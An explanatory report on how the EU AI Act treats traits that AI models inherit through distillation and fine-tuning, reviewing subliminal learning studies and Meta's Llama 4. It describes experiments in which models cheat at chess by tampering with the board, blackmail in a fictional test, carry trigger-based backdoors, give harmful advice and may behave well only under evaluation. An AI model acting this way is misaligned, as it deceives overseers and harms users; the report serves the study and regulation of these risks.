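# Do the EU's rules for general-purpose AI cover traits that models inherit from other models?

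## The EU rules and the ways one model can take on another's behaviour

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it covers AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that underlie such products and can competently do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's 2021 proposal did not include this chapter; Parliament and the Council added it during negotiations. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and models by their capabilities.

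Developers now train many of these models partly on text that other models wrote. A model trained this way can pick up habits, including some its developer never wanted. The chapter on general-purpose models has no rule written specifically for this, so any answer has to come from rules made for other purposes.

### Two routes of inheritance

Suppose a travel agency wants a small, cheap model to answer customers' questions about bookings. Writing tens of thousands of sample answers by hand would take months, so the agency sends a list of questions to a large commercial model, collects the answers overnight and trains its small model on them. The answers are synthetic data, meaning training data generated by an AI model. In this procedure, called distillation, the small model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of the large model (the teacher). In a stricter technical version, the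 student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next word. This requires deeper access to the teacher, while training on finished text requires little more than a customer account.

The agency wants the teacher's competence, but it may also get some of the teacher's habits. If the teacher tends to recommend big hotel chains over family guesthouses, many of the sample answers will too, and the student will learn that preference along with the facts about luggage and refunds. A lasting behavioural tendency like this is a trait. Other examples are a bias against some group of people or a readiness to deceive. An employee who read the sample answers might well notice the preference for hotel chains, but reading the data doesn't always reveal traits. In some experiments, students have picked up traits from data that showed no sign of them.

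Most companies build a model by downloading the weights of an existing one (the numbers that determine how it responds) and training it further on their own material, which is called fine-tuning. The new model keeps the tendencies of the original, called the base model, unless fine-tuning happens to remove them. A model can therefore inherit a trait through weights, when a developer fine-tunes it from another model, or through outputs, when a developer trains it on what another model wrote. Both can happen at once. The agency's small model, for example, might start from one company's weights and be trained on the outputs of a second company's model.

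For a regulator, the main difference between weights and outputs is how easily they can be traced. A developer knows which weights it downloaded and under what licence. But people sell model outputs and post them on websites as ordinary text, so a developer that later crawls the web collects them without having chosen a teacher model.

### The two tiers of duties

The model rules apply only to general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rough test for identifying them. A model normally counts if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, a measure of compute). Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset takes about that much compute. The test has exceptions in both directions, because the deciding factor is how general the model is. The duties fall on the provider, which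 is the company that develops the model (or has it developed) and places it on the EU market under its own name. Offering the model through an online interface or building it into an app counts as placing it on the market. The duties apply wherever the provider is based.

Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four main duties. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the text as it has stood since 27 July 2026. The provider must:

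- keep technical documentation, including the training and testing process and the results of evaluations, and hand it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies;
- give information to system providers, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training.

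The information for system providers should help them understand what the model can and cannot do. According to the European Commission, it includes the type and provenance of the training data, so a system provider might learn from it that the model had a teacher. But Article 53 requires model providers to share this information with companies that intend to integrate the model into an AI system. A company that only trains its own model on the outputs does not fit that description, so the article's wording does not require the teacher's provider to share the information with it.

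Stricter rules apply to models with systemic risk, roughly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A provider whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model should not be classified as having systemic risk. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

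There is disagreement over whether 10^25 is still the right figure. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite calls for one from experts and EU governments. The figure was still in the Act at the end of July.

### The open-source exemption

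Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source models from the first two duties, the technical documentation and the information for system providers, if the licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model and the provider publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Open-source providers from outside the EU also need not appoint a representative there. The European Commission adds that a provider which monetises the model does not qualify. All providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a training data summary, and the exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

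This matters for inheritance through weights because open models are the easiest to fine-tune, yet the law guarantees the least documentation to developers who build on them. Those developers can read the training data summary and whatever the provider has published about architecture and use, but they have no right to see the results of the provider's own tests. They can run their own tests with full access to the weights, while customers of a closed model have to test it without seeing the weights.

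### What each text is worth in law

Four texts recur in this area, and they differ considerably in legal force. The Act is binding law in every member state. The template for the training data summary gets its legal force from Article 53(1)(d) of the Act, which requires providers to use the AI Office's template for the summary.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission understands the Act's terms. They do not bind anyone outside the Commission, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the Guidelines, so a provider that departs from them does not break the law by doing so but should expect a dispute with the Commission, which imposes the fines. Much of what matters for inherited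 traits depends on this non-binding text, including the rule that a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

The Code of Practice, also from July 2025, is voluntary and has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A provider that signs it can cite it as evidence of compliance. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. Under Articles 53 and 55, a company that follows a harmonised European standard has a presumption of conformity, so far as the standard covers the duty in question. The Code carries no such presumption, and a recital in the 2026 amendments describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". In principle, the Commission could find a signatory in breach even if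 it had followed the Code fully.

### Dates, powers and the first requests

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. The AI Office worked with providers informally during that year, and promised signatories of the Code that it would treat incomplete compliance as good faith. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes the supervision of that period as very cooperative.

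According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If a 2024 model serves as teacher to one released in 2026, the student's provider must already publish a training data summary, but the teacher's provider may not publish one for another year.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing an information request is enough to incur a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

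The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler, it expected providers to have checked by then whether their models counted as general-purpose or systemic-risk, and to have drafted their documentation. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions on Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the subjects were cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name the companies. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November about recent safety incidents, the companies' response to them, and reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. None of these accounts lists training on other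 models' outputs among the subjects.

Outsiders can also prompt the AI Office to act. It has opened a complaint tool for the public, a channel for whistleblowers and another for system providers. System providers can use theirs when a model's provider falls short on matters such as documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. A company that discovers strange behaviour in a model it bought can therefore complain, but it has to connect the behaviour to one of the provider's duties.

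### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Cooley reports that it became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July. It mainly postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. It does not change the core rules for general-purpose models in Articles 51 to 55 or the dates from which they apply.

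The amendments make some peripheral changes that matter. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by an implementing act, a formal legal measure. It now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The AI Office is now the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. The amendments also rewrite parts of Article 25, which governs the obligations that companies in a high-risk system's supply chain have to one another.

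A new Article 4a bears more directly on inherited bias. Data protection law tightly restricts the use of sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, but it is hard to check a model for discrimination without such data. Article 4a lets providers of AI models process it, exceptionally and under strict safeguards, when strictly necessary to detect and correct biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The article thus gives a provider that suspects its model has inherited a prejudice firmer legal ground for checking, but it expressly creates no obligation to look for bias.

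The Guidelines seem to be unchanged. They provide for their own review, but in May 2026 the Commission's website still offered the version of 18 July 2025. Around June, the AI Office published answers to frequently asked questions about the model rules, which CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes as a compilation from webinars and consultations. The template also dates from July 2025 and does not appear to have been revised. The omnibus does not change the provision on which the template is based.

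### Where a trait fits in

The duties in this chapter of the Act depend on whether a model is general-purpose, who its provider is, how much compute went into it and what data it was trained on. Traits are not among these factors, so a trait matters legally only when a duty based on one of them covers it.

The rules can easily miss an inherited trait such as the travel agency model's tendency to recommend hotel chains. If the agency fine-tuned a downloaded model with a modest amount of compute, it is probably not the provider of a general-purpose model, and the duties in Article 53 would not apply to it. If it is a provider, it must document its tests and their results, but there will be no result to document if nobody tested the hotel recommendations. Its training data summary might show that another model wrote some of the training text, but would not describe that model's preferences.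 Article 55 comes closer, because it requires providers to look for risks and their sources, but it covers only systemic risks in the most capable models. A tendency to recommend hotel chains is hardly a systemic risk, though a readiness to deceive might be one in a large enough model.

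## The owl experiments: traits passed on through unrelated data

The travel agency's sample answers mentioned hotels, but a student model can also pick up a trait from outputs that have nothing to do with it. Researchers call this subliminal learning. Cloud, Le and colleagues first described it in *Subliminal Learning* in July 2025, and *Nature* published an extended version in April 2026. The team included researchers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Owain Evans of the research group Truthful AI.

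The researchers found the effect by accident. Co-author Anna Sztyber-Betley recalls in Science in Poland's *AI models can secretly pass preferences to other systems, researchers find* that the team was studying a chatbot that had turned hostile after training on flawed program code. When they asked it for random numbers, it kept producing 666 and 420. They removed the numbers with bad associations and fine-tuned a second model on the rest, and the second model showed signs of the same hostility.

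### How the experiment works

The best-known version uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a preference for owls.

1. The researchers give the model a system prompt (a standing instruction) which states that it loves owls. This is the teacher. In other runs they create the trait by fine-tuning.
2. They ask the teacher to continue short sequences of numbers, many thousands of times.
3. A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the required format.
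4. They fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the original model, on the remaining sequences. The student never receives the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues repeated the experiment on an open model. A typical request lists five numbers and asks for up to ten more, each with at most three digits.

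The two controls are the original model before any fine-tuning and a student fine-tuned in the same way on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal. The second control rules out the possibility that training on any list of numbers makes a model name owls.

The journal's press release, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (Nature Asia, 2026), reports that student models named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a neutral teacher. Before the training, the model usually named the dolphin as its favourite.

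The team looked for signs of the owl trait in the data. They asked language models to classify the sequences, tested whether a model would pick up the trait from examples in its prompt, and checked many sequences by hand. None of this worked reliably. Sztyber-Betley does mention a few suggestive numbers. The owl teacher often wrote 121, and figure 121 in *Birds of America* shows a snowy owl. But if such associations explained the effect, a model from another company should be able to learn from them too, and in the team's tests it could not.

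### Misalignment, code and reasoning

The team also tested a more serious trait, using a misaligned teacher, meaning one that gives harmful or hostile answers its developers would not want. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can produce this behaviour on subjects unrelated to code. The students learned from number sequences, again without 666 and similar numbers, and still gave harmful answers. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, one student replied, "The best solution is to murder him in his sleep", which Live Science used as a headline. In another reply, a student suggested ending suffering by eliminating humanity.

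Students also picked up a preference from program code, and misalignment from chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In the chain-of-thought experiment, the teacher solved maths problems, and the researchers kept only solutions that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment. Students trained on a misaligned teacher's reasoning still became misaligned, while those trained on aligned teachers' reasoning did not. This experiment is closer to commercial practice than the one with number lists, because developers do train models on other models' worked solutions.

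### Why the starting weights matter

Each of a neural network's weights can affect much of what it does, so a change that produces a preference for owls also slightly alters which numbers the model picks. Training a student model with the same starting weights on those numbers can change its weights in a similar way, giving it a preference for owls too.

Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this. According to their theorem, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about, provided that both started from the same weights. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), which extends the idea to quantum neural networks, reduces the core of the proof to a formula:

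student's first step ∝ JᵀJ Δθ

Δθ is the change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher. J is a table showing how much each number in the model's output changes when each weight changes a little. Multiplying J by Δθ gives approximately the difference between the teacher's outputs and the student's, which is all the information the student gets. Multiplying that difference by Jᵀ, which is J with its rows and columns swapped, turns it back into a change in weights.

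The dot product of the step and Δθ is the squared length of JΔθ, which cannot be negative. To a first approximation, then, the step never leads away from the teacher, and it leads towards the teacher whenever the trait has changed the outputs used for training at all. The argument does not depend on what the outputs mean, so it still holds if every mention of owls is removed.

The argument no longer holds if the teacher and student start from different weights. The gap between their outputs then also reflects their different starting points, and their outputs respond differently to changes in their weights. Training the student to match the teacher's outputs therefore does not necessarily move its weights along Δθ.

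The theorem covers less than the experiments do. It describes one small training step, whereas fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* notes that later steps may go in the wrong direction once the teacher has moved far from the common starting point. The theorem also concerns a teacher whose weights have changed, but in the main owl experiment the teacher was the original model, with the same weights and an extra instruction.

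Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love owls shifts the model's internal activity in a particular direction, called a steering vector, and the student learns to produce a similar shift without the instruction. They also compared two variants of the open model OLMo 3 and found that each variant's direction helped to predict the other's number sequences, but this did not happen between unrelated model families.

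### The handwritten-digit experiment

Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this 100 times with different random starting weights. Their network has one output for each of the ten digits and three spare outputs that stand for nothing. They trained the teacher on images of digits, using only the ten digit outputs. Then they trained a student with the same starting weights to match the teacher's three spare outputs, using only images of random noise.

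The student had never seen a digit or a label, yet on average it recognised 55% of the digits in the standard test, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Hidden associations cannot explain this, because random noise has no connection with digits.

Kitkana and Arora also used the small network to check what happens after the first step. They found that about 78% of updates, besides matching the spare outputs, pushed the student very slightly towards better digit recognition. When they removed this small component from every update, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student still matched the spare outputs as well as before. In this network, at least, the mechanism in the theorem operates throughout training.

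Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, worked out the mathematics of the same experiment. With more spare outputs, the student learns more of the teacher's skill, and noise works better than real images because it exercises more of the network. In their tests, nothing transferred unless teacher and student had the same starting weights. However, DAIR.AI Academy's summary *Subliminal Learning* reports that the *Nature* version includes transfer between digit networks with different starting weights.

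### Teachers and students with different base models

In the original study, whether a trait passed between language models depended mainly on whether they shared a base model. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed on the preference to students based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not to students based on Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Transfer also failed between most of the different GPT models the team tried. It worked only between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved intermediate state of a model.

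Later work has found this limit to be less strict. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small open models whose starting weights and training data they knew and could vary. They ran each teacher-student pair with many training settings and counted how often a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student exceeded every control | Median rise in those runs |
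|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but a different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and a different order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The rises show, in percentage points, how much more likely the student became to name the animal. All four rows are well above chance, so transfer does not require a shared base model. But without one, most attempts failed and the successes were usually small. The largest rise between Pythia models with different starting weights and data order was an exception, at 61 points. The strongest Pythia results across models often needed long training that also damaged the student's command of language. Feng and colleagues also found only weak transfer across base models.

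Transfer between models was more consistent when Tang and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of on finished text. The preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. But the preference was partly visible in the training signal, because a teacher that prefers bears gives the word "bear" a higher probability even where the word never appears in the text. When the researchers excluded animal names from the signal, transfer from a Pythia model to a larger one almost vanished.

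Ordinary prose can also carry a preference from one model family to another. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment by Draganov and colleagues, who called this phantom transfer. A teacher model with a preference for, say, the United Kingdom answered everyday questions, and the researchers removed every answer that a keyword filter or a language model flagged as hinting at the country. Student models from other families still acquired the preference. Follow-up work found faint traces of meaning in the remaining answers, which people and language models could often identify. For example, a text can mention rain without mentioning London. Phantom transfer is therefore better understood as ordinary inheritance through very weak clues than as a refutation of the base-model limit.

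### Training settings and countermeasures

Researchers have also disagreed about whether subliminal learning is robust enough to matter. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued in June that it is a fragile by-product of one training method, LoRA. This form of fine-tuning uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In their tests, the effect was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

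The researchers also found that the transfer of traits depended on context. They trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves, keeping Qwen's default system prompt in place. With the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers. Without it, the figure was 13%, not far above the untrained model's 9%.

In November, Feng and colleagues refuted the claim about LoRA by showing that the pattern came from using the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the smallest add-ons transferred traits most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred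 the preference strongly. Tang and colleagues also found transfer without LoRA.

Whether a data set is safe therefore depends partly on how a developer trains on it. A model is unlikely to pick up a trait if a company fine-tunes all of its weights on a few thousand examples, but it can pick one up from the same data if the company uses LoRA, the usual choice on a small budget.

Developers often limit the side effects of fine-tuning by penalising a model for moving far from its original state. In the same study, Feng and colleagues expected such penalties to suppress the hidden trait, but in most of their tests the penalties strengthened it. They suspect this happens because penalties favour easy solutions, and a simple preference is an easy way for the student to fit the teacher's data.

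A related method, liminal training, keeps the student close to the original model early in training, then gradually loosens that constraint. Its inventors reported success with small language models, but in the digit experiment, Kitkana and Arora found that it lowered accuracy only from 55% to 49%. They could block the transfer completely with the method described above, but only because they knew which trait to look for and could measure it at every step.

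The most dependable precaution is currently to use a teacher and a student from unrelated base models, though this does not fully prevent traits from passing between them.

### More complex traits

Favourite animals are simple traits, and the original paper lists this as a limitation. A readiness to deceive, or to cheat only when nobody is checking, is more complicated. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), written partly by members of the original team, tested whether more complicated behaviour can also pass through unrelated data.

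In one experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game that it could win only by tampering, for example by overwriting the board position. It then wrote number sequences. Students trained on those sequences tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the untrained model and at most 7% for control students.

In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The students were trained only on numbers, but afterwards they answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names. A hidden behaviour set off by a trigger is called a backdoor, and a tester who never uses the trigger will not find it.

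Models can also pass on skills. After training on the teacher's answers to unrelated everyday questions, a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60%, while a control student's stayed at 27%. No system prompt that the researchers tried matched this improvement, and a steering vector achieved only part of it. The explanation that Blank and colleagues offer for simple preferences may therefore not cover every inherited trait.

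The results have limits that affect who is at risk. Teacher and student shared a base model, and every student fell short of its teacher. In the chess experiment, the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens (words or parts of words), which an ordinary customer may not get. In an experiment on a mathematical prediction task, the skill was passed on only when such probabilities were available. Sztyber-Betley herself calls subliminal learning a weak effect and says not every paragraph of AI-generated text contains a hidden message.

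### Traits that show in the data

Most inheritance needs no special explanation, because the trait is visible in the teacher's answers, as the preference for hotel chains was. A student model can learn flattery, refusals of harmless requests and the assumption that nurses are women in this way.

*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) tested whether a student model picks up political censorship from its teacher. The teacher was Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B, which often refuses to answer questions on subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs or repeats state-media claims about them. By Conmy's measure, it denied documented facts on these subjects about 44% of the time. The student, a small Llama model from Meta, did so about 1% of the time before training. After Conmy trained it on Qwen's answers to 20,000 general prompts and 660 prompts about China, its denial rate rose to 48%. When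 a more honest model answered the 660 prompts instead, the rate was about 5%.

A developer may have to check more than the answers on sensitive subjects, despite what those two figures suggest. Conmy also trained a student without the 660 prompts and without the four of the 20,000 general items that a classifier flagged as sensitive with regard to China. The student still denied about 35% of the facts. Subliminal learning of the kind seen in the owl experiments is an unlikely cause, because Llama and Qwen are different model families. Conmy leaves the explanation open, and follow-up work points to more general political content in the answers.

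He found something similar with blackmail. Anthropic designed a fictional test in which a model can protect its goals by threatening to reveal an affair. Google's Gemma 4 31B blackmails almost every time. Training an Nvidia model on Gemma's answers to ordinary prompts raised its blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the role-play prompts, about 4% of the data, made no difference. Having another model rewrite the answers to those prompts reduced the rate to about 9%. A smaller Qwen base model, however, picked up almost none of the trait.

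Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports the same difficulty with a version of Gemini. It examines three "hereditary traits": negative emotion, confusion about dates, and blackmail in Anthropic's test. Filtering unwanted behaviour out of the fine-tuning data often worked surprisingly poorly.

Inheritance thus ranges from visible to hidden. At the visible end, the trait is plain in the data, and a developer can correct it by supplying better answers. At the hidden end, the data contain only numbers or noise, and the trait passes on mainly because the two models share their starting weights. Cases such as the leftover censorship lie in between. The data may contain clues, but nobody would pick out any single item as an example of the trait, and the effect can cross from one model family to another.

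### What a rule would have to ask for

A rule that required developers to inspect their training data would catch traits that are visible in the data. It would work best if it also required developers to correct the bad examples they found, since deleting them often achieves little. Inspection would not catch traits passed on through unrelated data, such as the preference for owls. An inspector also could not certify a data set as harmless in general, because the same numbers can have almost no effect in one training run and a strong effect in another.

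To catch hidden inheritance in advance, a rule would have to require disclosure of both the teacher that produced the data and the base model the student started from, because the risk is greatest when the two are related. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether two models are related, as with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, so the disclosure would have to cover each model's ancestry as well as its name. The travel agency would run little risk of hidden inheritance if it bought answers from one company and trained another company's model on them. The risk would be higher if it used the first company's fine-tuning service to train a closely related model on those answers, which is essentially how the original GPT experiments worked.

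Evaluators who know which teacher model was used know where to look for inherited traits, but not which traits the student has learned. The *Nature* paper, as quoted by Live Science, recommends that safety evaluations examine the origins of models and training data as well as behaviour. Whether providers disclose the teacher models they use under the current rules is a separate question.

A duty to test the finished student would cover traits however the student acquired them, but only those that somebody thought to test for. Testing for the teacher's known traits is a sensible start but not enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits can increase along with the teacher's own, so testing only for the original trait can miss some of the effect.

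The form of a test also affects whether it detects an inherited trait. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but then brought up the teacher's animal in everyday answers. Because of what Nief and colleagues found about context, testers would also have to vary the system prompt, and they might still miss a backdoor. Cloud and colleagues add that a model might behave well only while being evaluated, and conclude that testers need to examine more than behaviour.

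Tools for looking inside a model are beginning to appear. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes how comparing a model's internal activity before and after training can reveal the implanted trait. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified the trait of nearly every student model in their study from that student's weights alone. Customers of a closed model usually cannot use these methods, so a rule that relied on them would have to require the provider to apply them or give an outside evaluator access to the model's internals.

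## Llama 4: released models taught by a larger unreleased one

In April 2025 Meta released two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and announced a third, Llama 4 Behemoth, which was several times larger and still in training. Meta had used Behemoth as a teacher, and its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), credits Behemoth with "substantial quality improvements" in Maverick.

Meta made both the teacher and the student, so it didn't need another company's permission to use one to train the other. It remains open whether the two models count as one under the AI Act, and whether the Act covers a teacher that its developer never releases.

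### How Behemoth taught Maverick

Meta trained Maverick by codistillation, in which teacher and student train over the same period. Usually the teacher is complete before the student learns from it. During pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, Behemoth calculated a probability for each possible next word. Meta reused these probabilities as targets for Maverick. Where Maverick's training text included new material, Meta ran Behemoth on it to get the missing targets. Maverick also learned from the actual next words, and Meta's training formula adjusted the balance between the two kinds of target during training. Meta describes this procedure only for Maverick, although it attributes the quality of both released models to distillation from Behemoth.

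Behemoth and Maverick differ in size and internal structure, so they cannot have started from identical weights, which makes the hidden kind of inheritance in the owl experiments less likely. But Maverick learned from Behemoth's probabilities, and Tang and colleagues found that preferences pass between different models much more consistently that way than through finished text. Their models were far smaller than Meta's, so the result only makes inheritance plausible here.

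Outsiders have no access to Behemoth, so they cannot compare it with Llama 4 to see whether a trait was inherited. Meta reports one relevant trait for Llama 4, which is political lean. It says the model answers with a strong lean on contentious subjects about half as often as Llama 3.3 did, but the announcement gives no separate figure for Behemoth.

Meta wrote in April 2025 that it was "not yet" releasing Behemoth. *The Llama 4 Herd*, a technical survey of the family, still described the model as a preview in January 2026. According to *Llama 4*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's personal website, Meta abandoned it because it performed poorly. The reason is uncertain because this is one person's account, but there is no sign that Meta ever released the model.

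### What the licence means for the EU

Meta had already decided in 2024 to withhold a forthcoming multimodal Llama model from the EU, according to Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*. Both released Llama 4 models are also multimodal, meaning they handle images as well as text. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires users to follow an Acceptable Use Policy, in which Meta withholds the licence rights from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. People in the EU may still use products that contain the models.

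Meta might therefore argue that it never placed Llama 4 on the EU market. Section 3.1.3 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) covers a similar situation, in which a developer supplies a model outside the EU and another company builds it into a system that it sells inside the EU. The Commission treats the developer as the model's provider unless the developer has excluded the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover building the model into systems intended for that market. If the developer has done this, the company selling the system becomes the provider of the model as well.

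Meta's clause is probably not enough, because it depends on where a company has its headquarters, not on where it sells. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* tells businesses based outside the EU that they may distribute products containing its multimodal models in the EU and have developers in their EU offices work with the models. An American company could build Maverick into an app and sell the app in Germany, and on the Commission's reading Meta would be Maverick's provider. Meta would also be the provider if it offered people in the EU its own assistant, Meta AI, running on Llama 4.

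The clause also weakens any claim to the open-source exemption, since a licence that gives European companies no right to use, modify or distribute the model can hardly qualify. Meta would therefore have to provide the technical documentation and the information for system providers, but it has until August 2027 because it released Maverick before August 2025.

Where the EU restriction does not apply, the licence lets developers train other models on Llama 4's outputs if the new models' names begin with "Llama". A trait that Maverick took from Behemoth could therefore pass to another company's model. That model's name would show its link to Llama, but not that Maverick was itself taught by Behemoth.

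### One model or two?

Providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's lifecycle, so the scope of this duty depends on where one model ends and another begins. In Section 2.2 of the Guidelines, the Commission interprets "model" broadly because techniques such as distillation and the merging of weights make models hard to separate. A model's lifecycle begins with "the large pre-training run". Any further development by the same provider is part of that lifecycle and does not create a new model.

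One can read this as placing Maverick in Behemoth's lifecycle. The Commission names distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary, and it responds by drawing the boundary widely. Companies also commonly turn an expensive large model into products by distilling smaller models from it. If each student counted as a new model, a company could leave the teacher unreleased, sell only the students, and treat the teacher's test results and known faults as facts about a different model.

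The case for treating Maverick as a new model rests on the words "large pre-training run", which the Commission defines in a footnote as the foundational run, on a large amount of data, that builds a model's general capabilities. Maverick went through its own such run. The rule about later work also covers only development "of the model", which leaves open whether the student counts as the same model as its teacher. Distillation need not change the teacher, and here it helped produce a second network with its own weights.

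The annex to the Guidelines supports this view. It lists computation that providers need not count, including the training of a parent model used in distillation, "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". This wording would make little sense if distillation always joined parent and student into one model. It also implies that they are sometimes the same, for example when a developer trains a model on its own earlier outputs.

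The timing of Llama 4 also suggests that Maverick is a separate model from Behemoth. Under section 2.2, later work belongs to the original model if it is "downstream" of the large pre-training run. Meta used Behemoth to train Maverick while both were still in pre-training, and released Maverick before Behemoth was finished.

Under the text, Maverick therefore looks like a separate model. The mention of distillation still makes sense on this reading, because distillation can be one stage in the student's own lifecycle. Maverick's lifecycle would include everything it learned from Behemoth, which would have a separate lifecycle. If Meta had instead made Maverick by removing parts of a finished Behemoth and then using distillation to repair the damage, Maverick would have had no foundational run of its own, and the Commission could reasonably treat both as one model.

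### What follows for Meta's duties

If Behemoth and Maverick are one model, Meta's documentation for Maverick has to start with Behemoth's pre-training and include the tests of Behemoth and their results. If the model also carried systemic risk, Meta would have to assess that risk across both stages. Meta would then have to treat a tendency to deceive that appeared in Behemoth as a finding about the model on the market, rather than a problem with an abandoned experiment.

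Treating teacher and student as one model also has advantages for providers. The European Commission requires documentation for each model on the market, so a company with several students from one teacher might argue that a single set is enough. It might also gain time, because the Guidelines apply the August 2027 deadline for older models throughout a model's lifecycle. The company could distil a new student in late 2026 from a teacher it had released in 2024 and claim the later deadline for both.

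If Maverick and Behemoth are separate models, Meta needs documentation only for Maverick, at least until it places Behemoth on the market. It would still have to describe Maverick's training process and data, which it could hardly do accurately without mentioning the teacher, but it would not have to include Behemoth's test results. If Maverick carried systemic risk, Meta would have to evaluate Maverick rather than Behemoth. It would also have to look for the sources of that risk, and a known fault in Behemoth would be an obvious place to start.

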